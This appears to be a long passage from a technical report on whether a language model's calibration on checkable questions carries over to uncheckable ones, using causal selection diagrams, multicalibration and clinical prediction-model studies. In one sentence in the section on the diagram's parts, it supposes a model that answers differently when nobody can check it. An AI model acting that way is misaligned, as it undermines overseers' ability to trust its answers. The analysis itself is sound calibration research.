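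Mixtures like this occur in real systems. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied estimates of whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, were correct. They first calibrated the estimates within each topic. Among answers on computer security with an estimate between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the estimates appeared well calibrated. But the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases the reasoning included more than one serious candidate answer. Only 50.0% of the final answers in those cases were correct, compared with 90.6% in the rest, although the average estimates for the two groups were nearly identical.

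These groups are small, with 53 answers in the more accurate one and, judging from the percentages, 34 in the other. If nine in ten answers in this range came from hesitant reasoning and each group's accuracy stayed the same, the transport formula gives an accuracy of about 54% for the range as a whole. A user who saw only the well-calibrated total would expect 75%.

### The score as a collider

In the example of documents and testimony, the feature whose mix changed was related to the truth. Calibration can also fail to transfer when the feature is unrelated to the truth, because the score may be a collider.

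Suppose a model looks for two things. One is an informative clue, such as a second witness. It is present for half of all statements, and 80% of statements are true when it is present and 20% when it is absent. The other is a style cue, official-sounding language, which is unrelated to both the clue and the truth. The model gives a score of 0.7 if it finds either one and 0.2 if it finds neither. Official language appears in 20% of the checkable questions but 80% of the uncheckable ones. Out of 100 questions of each sort:

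| What the model finds | Score | Share true | Checkable questions | Uncheckable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second witness, any style | 0.7 | 80% | 50 | 50 |
| Official style only | 0.7 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 20% | 40 | 10 |
| True statements among those scored 0.7 | | | 42 of 60 (70%) | 48 of 90 (53%) |

On the checkable questions, the model is perfectly calibrated at both of its scores. On the uncheckable ones, only 53% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true. Half of all statements are true in both sets, and second witnesses are equally common and informative. The sets differ only in how often people use official language.

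In the selection diagram, S points into style, and both style and the second witness point into the score. The score is therefore a collider on the path from S to the truth, which runs through style, the score and the witness. A calibration curve conditions on the score by definition, which opens the path. The researchers in the language-skill example could get the right answer without conditioning on skill, but anyone who uses a probability has to condition on it.

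This problem is easy to miss. Across all 100 checkable questions, statements are true half the time with or without official language, so an analyst who checks whether style predicts truth will find nothing and may leave style out. But among the 60 questions that score 0.7, 10 of the 20 statements with official language are true, compared with 32 of the 40 without it. Style predicts truth at a fixed score because a high score without official language can only have come from a second witness.

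The analyst can use this to repair the curve. Conditioning on style as well as the score blocks the path from S, so the truth rates of 50% and 80% carry over to the uncheckable questions. Of the 90 uncheckable questions that score 0.7, 80 are in official language and 10 are not, and

$$\tfrac{80}{90} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{10}{90} \times 0.8 = 0.53.$$

It is enough for the analyst to know which feature of the evidence changed in frequency and to measure it on both the checkable and the uncheckable questions, even if that feature is unrelated to the truth. The analyst does not need to record whether there was a second witness.

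### A score that already uses all the evidence

There is one kind of predictor for which none of this reweighting is necessary. Suppose that the score equals the truth rate for every body of evidence, so that F = P(Y=1 | E) everywhere. Then every $e$ that gets score p has a truth rate of p, and the transport formula becomes

$$P^*(Y=1 \mid F=p) = \sum_e p \, P^*(e \mid F=p) = p.$$

If a model gives the same score only to equally strong evidence, its calibration doesn't depend on the mix of evidence. In the example, such a model would assign 0.8 when there is a second witness and 0.2 when there is not, and it would ignore the style. If two bodies of evidence share a score but have different truth rates, some mix of them breaks the calibration, so only a model of this kind stays calibrated under every change in the frequency of evidence.

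Scientist AI's Predictor has a similar training target. But a predictor can be calibrated in the ordinary sense without having this property, as the style example shows. The property also protects only against changes in the mix. If the same denial is less trustworthy on uncheckable questions, even a predictor that gives it exactly the right weight on checkable questions will be overconfident on the uncheckable ones.

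This condition also can't be verified directly for a system that reads text. Two questions almost never come with exactly the same documents, so each body of evidence occurs once, with one answer, and a truth rate can't be estimated from a single answer. Support overlap, taken literally, also fails because the evidence doesn't repeat. An analyst has to group similar evidence and assume that the differences within a group don't matter.

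### Multicalibration

Multicalibration puts this grouping into practice. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use a definition that, in the notation here, requires

$$\big|\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, c(E)\, w(F)\, (Y - F) \,\right] \big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every function c in one chosen collection and every function w in another. In the simplest case, c is 1 for questions in some group and 0 for all others, and w does the same for a range of scores. The expression is then the average gap between truth and score among questions in that group and range, multiplied by the share of all questions that fall there. The groups may overlap. If they include every single body of evidence, and the tolerance ε is zero, the only predictor that passes is the one with F = P(Y=1 | E). With fewer groups, multicalibration is an approximation to it.

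A common algorithm finds the combination of group and score where correcting the gap would most reduce the predictor's error, replaces the score there with the observed truth rate, and repeats until no large gaps remain. Given documents and testimony as groups, it would split the 0.7 into 0.8 and 0.6. Given official language as a group, it would change the 0.7 to 0.5 for statements in official language and 0.8 for the others. These new scores would stay calibrated however common official language became. Other changes could still make them miscalibrated, because the model would assign 0.5 to all statements in official language, with or without a second witness. If only one statement in ten had a second witness, the truth rate at that score would fall to 26%.

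Ye and Li (2026) prove in *Multicalibration Boosting* that under covariate shift, a predictor that is multicalibrated on the source stays approximately multicalibrated on the target. The extra error depends on how well the functions used in the audit can approximate the density ratio, which is how many times more common each kind of case is in the target than in the source. This ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for official language and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for other language. An analyst can therefore choose groups without knowing the target in advance, but those groups have to be able to describe how the target differs from the source.

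The guarantee also weakens for rare groups, because the definition multiplies each gap by the group's size. If a group makes up 1% of the source, a tolerance of 0.001 allows an average error of 0.1 within it. A target made up entirely of such cases could have an error that large. This matters when the checkable questions that most resemble the uncheckable ones are only a small part of the record.

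In simulations, Ye and Li applied the correction to groups and shifts they had not specified in advance. Corrections based on decision trees, which can pick out complicated combinations of features, reduced the calibration bias considerably, while constant and linear corrections did little. When Ye and Li hid the variables that defined the groups, even decision trees barely reduced the bias, because a correction cannot use features that are not recorded.

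Fedorova and colleagues provide some evidence about which features to record. They grouped the language model's answers by properties of its written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. Adding these groups to the topic groups reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question-answering benchmarks.

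Fedorova and colleagues also corrected the estimates using only properties of the reasoning, and calibration within topics improved even though the correction had never used the topics. Hesitant reasoning was a sign of overconfidence in both nutrition and applied ethics. Such a correction could plausibly carry over to new subjects better than one fitted topic by topic. Their tests across benchmarks also suggest this, although each predictor still did best on the benchmark it was fitted to. But all of these benchmarks have answer keys. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor corrected on trivia may perform badly on politics, and they treat the need for representative data with known answers as the main limitation of all such methods.

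Futami and Ishida show that the answers to individual questions are sometimes unnecessary. Suppose we know that 40% of the statements in some population are true, and we have a random sample of the true ones, half of which score 0.7. Then 20% of all statements are both true and scored 0.7. If 30% of all statements have that score, two-thirds of those are true, and we can calculate this without labeling any false statements. They extend the idea to multicalibration and to two unlabeled populations whose proportions of true statements are known and different. Uncheckable questions rarely meet these conditions, because no one can collect a random sample of the true statements and the overall proportion is usually as uncertain as the individual answers.

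### Assessing a model without target outcomes

Medical statisticians met the same problem when a hospital wants to use a risk model developed elsewhere and knows its own patients' characteristics but not yet their outcomes. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) gave an early general method for estimating how well the model will perform there. The method builds on older work in computer science on covariate shift, and its two assumptions match those of the transport formula, with patients' characteristics in place of evidence.

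The main measure is the mean squared error. The analyst pools patients from both populations and estimates the odds that a patient with a given combination of characteristics comes from the target population. Each source patient in the test data receives a weight proportional to those odds, so patients typical of the target count more. The weighted average of the squared errors estimates the model's error in the target. This method requires the relation between characteristics and outcomes to be the same in both populations, but the model doesn't have to capture that relation correctly.

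Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable a prediction error modifier if the size of the model's errors varies with it. When such a variable has a different distribution in the target, the source error is a poor estimate of the target error. In the example above, official language is a prediction error modifier even though it is unrelated to the truth.

The same weights can correct a calibration curve. In the style example, checkable questions in official language get a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1/4. Among the checkable questions that score 0.7, the 20 in official language count as 80, of which 40 are true, and the 40 others count as 10, of which 8 are true. That gives 48 out of 90, or 53%, as before. But the estimate now rests mostly on 20 questions. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 60 weighted questions are equivalent to about 25 unweighted ones, and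 that number falls quickly as the two populations become less alike.

Later work extended the method. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) estimates other measures of performance in the target, including sensitivity, the share of actual cases that a test detects. Some of its estimators are doubly robust, so they remain valid if either the weights or a separate model of the outcomes is correct. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) applies the approach to students whose outcomes are partly unobserved and describes the two assumptions as standard in the field. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) examines how much the conclusions would change if the assumptions were wrong.

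A model can become better at ranking cases by risk without becoming well calibrated. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, found 18 papers on building clinical prediction models that work in new populations. One of them combined models from different healthcare databases and tested the result on a database that had not been used to build it. The combined model ranked patients by risk better, but its probabilities were still poorly calibrated.

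Dong and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method that penalizes an image classifier whenever source and target images with the same score differ in their estimated average truth rate. In one experiment, the source was handwritten digits and the target was photographs of house numbers. Without any correction, one of their classifiers had an average gap of 61.9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on the photographs. A standard method that rescales the scores using labels from the source, the checkable cases, reduced the gap only to 61.3 points. The new method reduced it to 21.5 points, but with labels from the target it would have been about 1 point. The new method depends on truth rates learned from handwriting, which are probably a poor guide to images that look so different. Support overlap is therefore doubtful, and reweighting the source cannot make up for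 kinds of images it doesn't contain.

However elaborate its statistics, every informative method has to assume some link between what can be observed in the target and what cannot. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) studies prediction sets, which list possible answers and must contain the true one with a chosen probability. It proves that if a method has no answers from the target and must keep its guarantee whatever the relation between inputs and answers there, its sets must be nearly useless in the worst case. For true-or-false statements and a 90% guarantee, the average set would have to contain at least 1.8 of the 2 possible answers.

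Equality of truth rates at a given score is one candidate for that link. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) compares it with two others for medical tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test is positive for 80% of people who later fall ill and 20% of those who do not. If half of the source population falls ill, 80% of the people with a positive result do. Now take a target population where only 20% fall ill. The first assumption is that a positive result still means an 80% risk. The second is that the test still detects 80% of future patients and gives a false alarm for 20% of the others, which makes the risk after a positive result 50%. The third is that the odds ratio is the same in both populations. The source data fit all three assumptions equally well, and the choice between the first two depends largely on whether the test measures a cause of the illness or an early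 effect of it.

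## Does it matter whether the model reasons from causes or from effects?

A doctor can predict a future heart attack from high cholesterol, which is a cause of heart attacks, or judge whether a patient is having one now from chest pain, which is an effect. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) use "causal prediction" for predicting an effect from its cause and "anticausal prediction" for predicting a cause from its effect. A program that reads handwritten digits makes anticausal predictions, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the program infers the intended digit from the image.

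Schölkopf and colleagues assume that we can't learn how a cause produces its effect from how common the cause is. If people in one city have higher cholesterol than people in another, that alone is no reason to think that a given level of cholesterol does more damage there. But when we reason from effect to cause, how common the cause is does matter. The share of people with chest pain who are having a heart attack depends on both how often heart attacks cause chest pain and how common heart attacks are.

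### Three small graphs

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) uses this asymmetry to work out when calibration carries over to a new setting and when discrimination does. Discrimination is how well a predictor separates true statements from false ones. It is usually measured by sensitivity, the share of true statements that score above some threshold, and specificity, the share of false statements that do not. The AUC, also called the C-statistic, summarizes both over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

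These measures treat true and false statements separately, so they depend on the distribution of the evidence given the truth, P(E | Y). Calibration depends on the reverse, P(Y | E). Van Amsterdam considers three graphs. With S for the difference between the settings, they are

$$
S \to E \to Y, \qquad S \to Y \to E, \qquad S \to Z,\; E \leftarrow Z \to Y.
$$

In the graph S → E → Y, the evidence causes the outcome, and the settings differ only in their mix of evidence. Conditioning on the evidence blocks the path from S to Y, so P(Y | E) is the same in both settings. A perfectly calibrated model therefore stays calibrated, given support overlap. Discrimination usually changes, because cases are harder to sort in a setting where more of them are borderline.

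"Perfectly calibrated" here means that the score equals the truth rate for every body of evidence. The model that relied on official language did not meet this standard. Schölkopf and colleagues add that a model fitted to limited data may be accurate only for the kinds of evidence that were common in the source.

In S → Y → E, the outcome causes the evidence, and the settings differ only in the base rate (the share of statements that are true). P(E | Y) is therefore the same in both settings, so sensitivity, specificity and the AUC carry over, but calibration does not.

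In the remaining graph, a third variable Z affects both the evidence and the outcome, and the populations differ only in the distribution of Z. Van Amsterdam's example is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, since smoking can cause both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of smokers and 1% of other people have lung cancer, and that half of smokers and 5% of others have yellow fingers. If smokers go from half of the population to a tenth, the cancer rate among people with yellow fingers falls from 9% to 6%, and the share of cancer patients with yellow fingers falls from 46% to 29%. Neither calibration nor discrimination is guaranteed to carry over unless the model also uses smoking status.

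According to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), covariate shift is typical of causal prediction, while label shift, a change in the base rate alone, is typical of anticausal prediction.

None of the three graphs has an arrow from S into the effect. Van Amsterdam leaves this arrow out partly on the assumption that causes and mechanisms vary independently. If the mechanism also differed, neither P(Y | E) nor P(E | Y) would carry over, and knowing the causal direction would not help.

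### One record, two answers

The direction of causation can matter even when every available number is the same. In an invented example, half of the checkable statements are true, and a certain clue is present for 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. A model that gives a probability of 0.80 that a statement is true when it sees the clue, and 0.20 when it does not, is perfectly calibrated on these statements. The clue is present for only 26% of the uncheckable statements.

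| | Checkable questions | Uncheckable, if the clue causes the outcome | Uncheckable, if the outcome causes the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with the clue | 50% | 26% | 26% |
| Statements that are true | 50% | 36% | 10% |
| True among those with the clue | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| True among those without it | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Clue present among true statements | 80% | 58% | 80% |
| Clue present among false statements | 20% | 8% | 20% |
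| AUC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The model's owner can fill in the whole column for checkable questions but only the top row of the column for uncheckable ones. Those numbers fit both graphs, yet a score of 0.80 on an uncheckable question is right under one graph and far too high under the other. More data would not help because, as Schölkopf and colleagues note, independence tests on two variables cannot show which is the cause.

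The figure of 31% comes from Bayes' rule with a base rate of 0.1:

$$
P^*(Y=1 \mid \text{clue}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31.
$$

With a base rate of 0.5, the same formula gives 0.80. The clue distinguishes true statements from false ones equally well in both cases, but at the lower base rate there are nine false statements for every true one, and a fifth of the false ones have the clue.

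Someone who knows that the outcome causes the clue can correct the scores without any answers from the target. If a share b of the uncheckable statements are true, the clue should be present in 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) of them. Setting this equal to 0.26 gives b = 0.1. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the general method, which works when no two base rates would produce the same distribution of evidence. But it assumes that the clue is still present for 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones. If deceivers have become better at faking the clue, the method will overestimate b.

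### What the medical evidence shows

Van Amsterdam illustrates the theorems with simulated patients in a screening program, a general practice and a hospital. For the prognostic model, which predicts a future outcome, each patient's risk depends on a measured feature in the same way everywhere, and only the distribution of the feature varies. For the diagnostic model, the share of patients who are ill is 20%, 33% or 50%, depending on the setting, and the illness raises a test result by the same average amount everywhere. Van Amsterdam trained both kinds of model in each setting and tested them in all three. The prognostic models stayed calibrated while their AUC changed, and the diagnostic models kept the same AUC while their calibration changed.

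The diagnostic models lost their calibration because the base rate of illness differed between settings. A test result halfway between the averages for ill and healthy patients is equally likely in both groups, so it leaves a patient's probability of illness at the base rate. A model trained in the screening program would put that probability at 20%, although half of such patients in the hospital are ill. The simulation shows the size and shape of the effect, but it cannot show that real settings differ in this way, because van Amsterdam built the assumptions into the data.

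For a test on real models, van Amsterdam used a registry of cardiovascular prediction models and a review by Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, which had collected 2,030 tests of such models on new patients. Of these, 1,170 tests of 342 models had the necessary information. For each one, van Amsterdam calculated the change in AUC as a fraction of the model's original advantage over chance, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.71 is a 30% loss. If diagnostic models predict causes from effects, these changes should vary less for them than for prognostic models. The variance was indeed about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 15.1.

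Only 16 of the tests were of diagnostic models, and they covered just 11 models. Such models are rare in the registry. An earlier count in the *Tufts PACE Clinical Predictive Model Registry* found 23 diagnostic models and 1,060 prognostic ones. With so few tests, the difference could have another cause, such as the diagnostic models having been tested on more similar patients. Van Amsterdam also concedes that treating every diagnostic model as anticausal may be too crude, since many include risk factors such as age.

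More importantly for calibration, the registry study tested only discrimination. Some measure of calibration was reported in 53% of the tests, but the methods were so inconsistent that Wessler and colleagues recorded only whether calibration had been assessed, not how good it was. The study therefore doesn't show whether calibration is more stable when the evidence causes the outcome, which is the half of the theory that someone relying on a model's probabilities needs.

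Other studies of prognostic models are discouraging. *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) tested 104 models from the same registry on patients from clinical trials. The median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about half of the loss came from the narrower range of patients in the trials, which fits van Amsterdam's account. But calibration deteriorated too. In the 132 tests that measured it, the median calibration slope was 0.64, where 1 is ideal and lower values mean the predictions are too extreme. At that slope, if a model's predictions are right at 50%, about 80% of the events it calls 90% likely actually happen. The median slope was 0.77 when the trial patients resembled the patients used to develop the model and 0.59 when they did not.

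Heart-risk models in Asia are an even clearer example. *Validity of the models predicting 10-year risk of cardiovascular diseases in Asia* found that the American Framingham model for coronary heart disease still ranked people well there, with an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.80 for women. But the number of cases was only 18% of what the model predicted for men and 25% for women. Good ranking with poor calibration is the pattern expected of a diagnostic model, although the Framingham model is prognostic.

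These failures are consistent with the theorem, which applies only if the model gives the right risk for every combination of features and nothing else about the outcome changes. Real models may overfit their original data, treatments improve, and diet or genes may differ between countries without appearing in the model. Each unrecorded difference in treatment, diet or genes amounts to an arrow from S into the outcome. Reasoning from causes removes one source of miscalibration, a shifting base rate, only if the model accounts for every cause that shifts.

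### When nothing changes

Van Amsterdam argues that if two settings differ in case-mix, a model's calibration or discrimination should change between them. A model that performs equally well in both by every measure has therefore probably been tested on much the same population twice, although people usually find such a result reassuring. A stable calibration curve is stronger evidence when the AUC has changed.

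*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found support for this in six groups of patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. The more two groups differed in patient characteristics and outcomes, the worse a model developed on one was calibrated on the other. The rank correlation was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. A successful test may thus show only that the hospitals treat similar patients. However, the paper's measure of difference combines characteristics and outcomes, so it does not show whether the mix of patients or the underlying risks made calibration worse.

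Van Amsterdam overstates the argument by writing that stable values of both measures "prove" the settings were not meaningfully different. A footnote in the same paper gives a counterexample in which low risks become lower and high risks move toward 50%. The first change makes patients easier to rank and the second makes them harder to rank, so the AUC can stay the same even though the population has changed considerably.

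### What should an analyst hold fixed?

Medical practice roughly follows the causal direction. When researchers apply results to a new population, they usually assume that the risks stay the same for a prognostic model, and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same for a diagnostic test. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* questions both habits by examining what would have to be true of the causes of a disease for these numbers to stay the same.

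The paper's example is a gene variant, APOE ε4, that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Not every carrier gets the disease and not every patient is a carrier, so there must be other causes. In the simplest model,

$$
Y = (M \lor A) \land N,
$$

where M is the marker (here, the gene), A stands for alternative causes that can take its place, and N for causes that everyone who gets the disease must have. The risk among carriers is then simply the frequency of N, if the three are independent. It carries over only if N is equally common in both populations. For the risk among non-carriers to carry over as well, A must also be equally common. Using the same risks everywhere therefore assumes that populations differ in their rates of Alzheimer's only because they differ in how many people carry the gene.

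Assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed is no safer for this kind of marker. Sensitivity stays the same only if a particular ratio between the alternative causes and the marker stays constant, and the paper finds no simple condition that would preserve specificity.

In a worked example, causes M, N and A have frequencies of 25%, 30% and 15% in the source and 30%, 40% and 20% in the target. The true risk among carriers rises from 30% to 40%. An analyst who carries over the source's risks predicts 30%, while one who knows the target's overall disease rate and carries over sensitivity and specificity predicts 43%. The paper proposes multiplying the odds of all three causes by the same factor, chosen to match the known disease rate, which gives 38%. In simulations, this method did best when the causes tended to rise and fall together, but no method was best in every case.

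This fits van Amsterdam's theorem. In a selection diagram, a difference in N or A would require a selection node pointing into the disease, and van Amsterdam's causal graph has none. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* gives reasons to doubt that omission, because few diseases vary between countries through a single measured cause. For diagnostic tests the arrow is reversed, and the paper suggests

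$$
M = (Y \lor A) \land N.
$$

The test is positive if the disease or something else (A) triggers it and whatever else a positive result requires (N) is present. Sensitivity and specificity are then stable if A and N are. That is also a strong assumption, which the paper suggests is why the accuracy of diagnostic tests varies so much in practice.

### Forecasts and hidden causes

These results come from medicine and statistics, so we can only infer what they imply for an AI model. Many of the questions that make up a model's track record ask about the future, and the evidence often includes causes of the outcome. For example, a drought reduces the harvest, and a law that has passed changes next year's tax revenue. Many uncheckable questions ask about the causes of something already observed, such as whether a negotiator was sincere or what started an outbreak, so the model has to reason from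 effects to causes.

Scientist AI is meant to reason both from causes and from effects. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal is for users to be able to ask it about future events and about candidate causes of observed data. Judging whether a recorded claim is true also means reasoning from effect to cause, because the 2026 theory paper by Bengio and colleagues treats the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why someone made it.

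A good record on forecasts might carry over to new forecasts if nothing but the mix of evidence changes. It would be much weaker evidence of calibration on hidden causes, because the probabilities of those causes also depend on base rates that nobody has measured. If half of the resolved broken promises were insincere from the start but only a tenth of the unresolved ones were, a model perfectly calibrated on the resolved cases could assign 0.80 where 0.31 was correct, even if it had learned exactly how insincere people talk.

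A model given the new base rate could correct for it, but language models do not always use base rates fully. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared how far a stated base rate moved models' judgments with how far Bayes' rule would have moved them. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, shifted in the right direction but by only 6% to 51% of the reference amount, measured in log-odds. In the example above, such a shift would lower the 0.80 to between 0.57 and 0.78, whereas the full correction would lower it to 0.31. Further training increased the weight given to the base rate in most models. The paper describes reading a probability from a base model's answer words as an idealization, since the model puts only about half of its probability on them.

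Models may also give too little weight to causes that nobody mentions. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro, problems in which two independent causes could produce one effect. The models estimated the probability of the effect in some problems and of a cause in others. Most treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient and gave less weight than people did to unmentioned ones. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the problems had no correct numerical answers, and stronger models have since replaced those tested. But in a real investigation, underestimating unmentioned causes would make a model too confident in the stated ones. If the clue in the earlier example occurred in 20% of false cases and a model assumed 5%, it would answer 0.94 instead of 0.80.

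Missing records would cause a different error. Let Y be an intention to deceive, M an incriminating message in the file, A an innocent reason for writing one, and N the message having been kept. Suppose that half of the people intend to deceive, a quarter have an innocent reason to write such a message, and 80% of messages survive in the checkable cases but only 40% in the uncheckable ones, regardless of who wrote them. When the file contains an incriminating message, the probability of an intention to deceive is 0.80 in both kinds of case. When it doesn't, the probability rises from 0.20 in the checkable cases to 0.40 in the uncheckable ones, because a clean file is weaker evidence of innocence when most messages are lost.

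### Mixed cases

A model can forecast an event without reasoning from its causes. An opinion poll comes before an election but mostly does not cause the result. The poll and the result both reflect voters' preferences, so their causal graph has the same structure as the one for yellow fingers. A model that relies on polls could lose its calibration when the electorate changes, even though every question it answers is about the future.

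Other forecasts combine a backward step with a forward one. To predict whether a government will break a treaty, a model may infer the government's intentions from its speeches and then judge how such intentions usually turn into actions. The Predictor does this when it averages over latent statements, a calculation that *Latent Coherence* writes as

$$
P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\, P(X \mid z),
$$

with the probabilities of the latent statements z inferred from the evidence. A record of such forecasts tests the total but not its parts. Suppose a government breaks the treaty only if it intends to. A model that puts the probability of that intention at 0.9 and the probability of acting on it at 0.5 forecasts a breach with probability 0.45. If the correct figures are 0.6 and 0.75, the forecast is still exactly right, while the judgment about intentions is far off.

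The evidence may include both causes of the answer, such as a negotiator's financial motive, and effects of it, such as a hesitant letter. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who want stable performance should use only causes or only effects where they can. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) describes a case where using both is safe, when the populations differ only in the recorded causes and the mechanism behind the effects is the same.

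An invented example shows how the recorded cause helps. Half of the negotiators with a financial motive are insincere, compared with a tenth of those without one. Whatever their motives, 80% of insincere negotiators and 20% of sincere ones write hesitant letters. A model that sees both the motive and a hesitant letter gives a probability of insincerity of 0.80 for a negotiator with a motive and 0.31 for one without, and both numbers stay correct however common motives are. A model that sees only the letter must give the same probability for every hesitant negotiator. If it is calibrated on checkable cases where half of the negotiators have a motive, it gives 0.63, but the correct probability is 0.39 in uncheckable cases where only a tenth do.

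The protection disappears if the checkable and uncheckable questions also differ in how the letters were written. Suppose negotiators in the uncheckable cases wrote more guardedly because their lawyers reviewed every draft. S then points into the letter, making it a collider between S and the negotiator's sincerity. Conditioning on the letter opens the path between them, even for a model that knows the motive.

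## What would a selection diagram for checkable and uncheckable questions look like?

Nobody seems to have published a selection diagram for checkable and uncheckable questions. The diagram below and its numerical examples were constructed for this report, although most of the diagram's parts come from published work on missing data and selection bias. The nearest published set-up is in the 2026 theory paper on Scientist AI, where Bengio and colleagues give each observation in the training data a selection variable that identifies which statement was observed. They treat these variables as causally exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model causes them. A diagram for uncheckable questions can't make that assumption, because whether calibration transfers depends on why people record some answers and not others.

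### The parts of the diagram

The unit of analysis is one question, as the unit in a drug trial is one patient. Every question contains a statement, such as "the negotiator never meant to keep the promise", and has a value for each variable in the diagram.

The topic, T, is what the question asks about, including its wording. The state of the world, W, consists of the circumstances that bear on the answer. For a question about next year's harvest, these include the weather and the price of fertilizer. For the question about the negotiator, they include his debts. T has an arrow into W because the topic determines which circumstances matter. T and W both have arrows into the truth, Y, because a statement's truth depends on what it claims and on the circumstances.

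The topic affects the evidence, E, because lawsuits produce more documents than private conversations do. The circumstances affect it because people write about them. The truth, Y, affects it only if the question is about something that has already happened. The diagram therefore includes an arrow from Y to E for questions about hidden causes, since an insincere negotiator may write hesitant letters, and omits it for forecasts, since next year's harvest cannot change this year's crop reports.

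The only arrow into the score, F, comes from the evidence. Leaving out other arrows assumes that the same evidence always gets the same score, which would be false for a model that answers differently when nobody can check its answers.

The last two variables describe the record, and they come from the missingness graphs that Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, use to show why data are incomplete. Their example is a school study of age, gender and obesity in which some students do not reveal their weight. Each incomplete variable gets an indicator for whether its value is missing, and a proxy that holds the value when it is available. Here the indicator is R, which equals 1 if someone records the answer, and the proxy is the recorded answer, $\tilde{Y}$:

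$$
\tilde{Y} = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } R = 1 \\ \text{blank} & \text{if } R = 0. \end{cases}
$$

(Mohan and Pearl use R = 1 for a missing value and mark the proxy with an asterisk, which here stands for the target.) The arrows so far are

$$
T \to W,\, Y,\, E \qquad W \to Y,\, E \qquad Y \to E \text{ (past events only)} \qquad E \to F \qquad Y \to \tilde{Y} \leftarrow R.
$$

The diagram still needs arrows into R, and the way people produce checkable questions suggests several. The system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. It kept 1,499 after removing duplicates and every question that did not get the top rating for quality, clarity and resolvability. This screening took place before the events, so it could depend only on the wording and on what was known at the time. R therefore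 gets arrows from T and E. It also gets an arrow from W, because some questions dropped out later. When an expert resolved 100 of the surviving questions by hand, 3 had no valid answer for lack of data, in one case because a US government shutdown had halted data collection.

### Is checkability a cause or a filter?

A selection node S is a cause, with arrows pointing to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between two populations. R is an effect of other variables, and it determines which members of a single population enter the data. Hünermund and Bareinboim point out this difference, which is easy to miss because they use the letter S and the name "selection diagram" for both.

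The two kinds of node belong to different problems. *Generalizability in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, 2014) separates transportability, which carries findings to another setting, from selection bias, which arises when variables in the analysis determine who gets into the sample. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) attributes selection bias to preferential selection or systematic missingness. Unanswered questions are a case of missingness, and most come from the same setting as the answered ones, since a bribe works the same way whether or not a court hears about it. R is therefore the natural starting point.

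The choice can change the conclusion. In the earlier example, where the truth causes the clue, the clue was present for 50% of the checkable statements and 26% of the uncheckable ones. If the sets differ only in their base rates, a statement with the clue is true 80% of the time in the checkable set and 31% of the time in the uncheckable set. Suppose instead that both sets come from one population and that people are more likely to settle a question when the clue is present. The truth still causes the clue, but a statement with the clue is now true 80% of the time in both sets, because people's choice of which questions to settle depends only on the clue.

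Even an analyst who knew every answer could misread this situation. Only 36% of the uncheckable statements would be true, compared with 50% of the checkable ones, and the clue would be present for 58% of the true uncheckable statements, compared with 80% of the true checkable ones. Both the base rate and the way the truth produces the clue would seem to differ, so the analyst might draw selection nodes into both Y and E and conclude that nothing transports, although no mechanism differs. Reasoning from effects to causes is a problem when the populations differ in what produces the truth, but not when people only filter questions by their evidence.

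S is the better choice when checkability changes what people do. Suppose that half of all suspects are guilty and that every innocent suspect denies the charge. Guilty suspects deny it 60% of the time if records could expose them and 95% if not. After a denial, the probability of guilt is 38% in the first case and 49% in the second. R comes after the denial and can't influence it, but the prospect of a check can. This prospect therefore needs its own node, with arrows into both E and R. The evidence, E, is then a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path R ← prospect → E ← Y.

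The truth must be independent of whichever node the analyst uses, given the evidence. For S, this is the condition from the transport formula. For R, it comes from Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), who prove in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that researchers can recover P(y | x) from a selected sample alone if and only if y is independent of selection given x. The "only if" matters more in practice, because if the graph fails this test, a larger selected sample or a better estimator won't help without outside data or further assumptions.

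### When only the evidence matters

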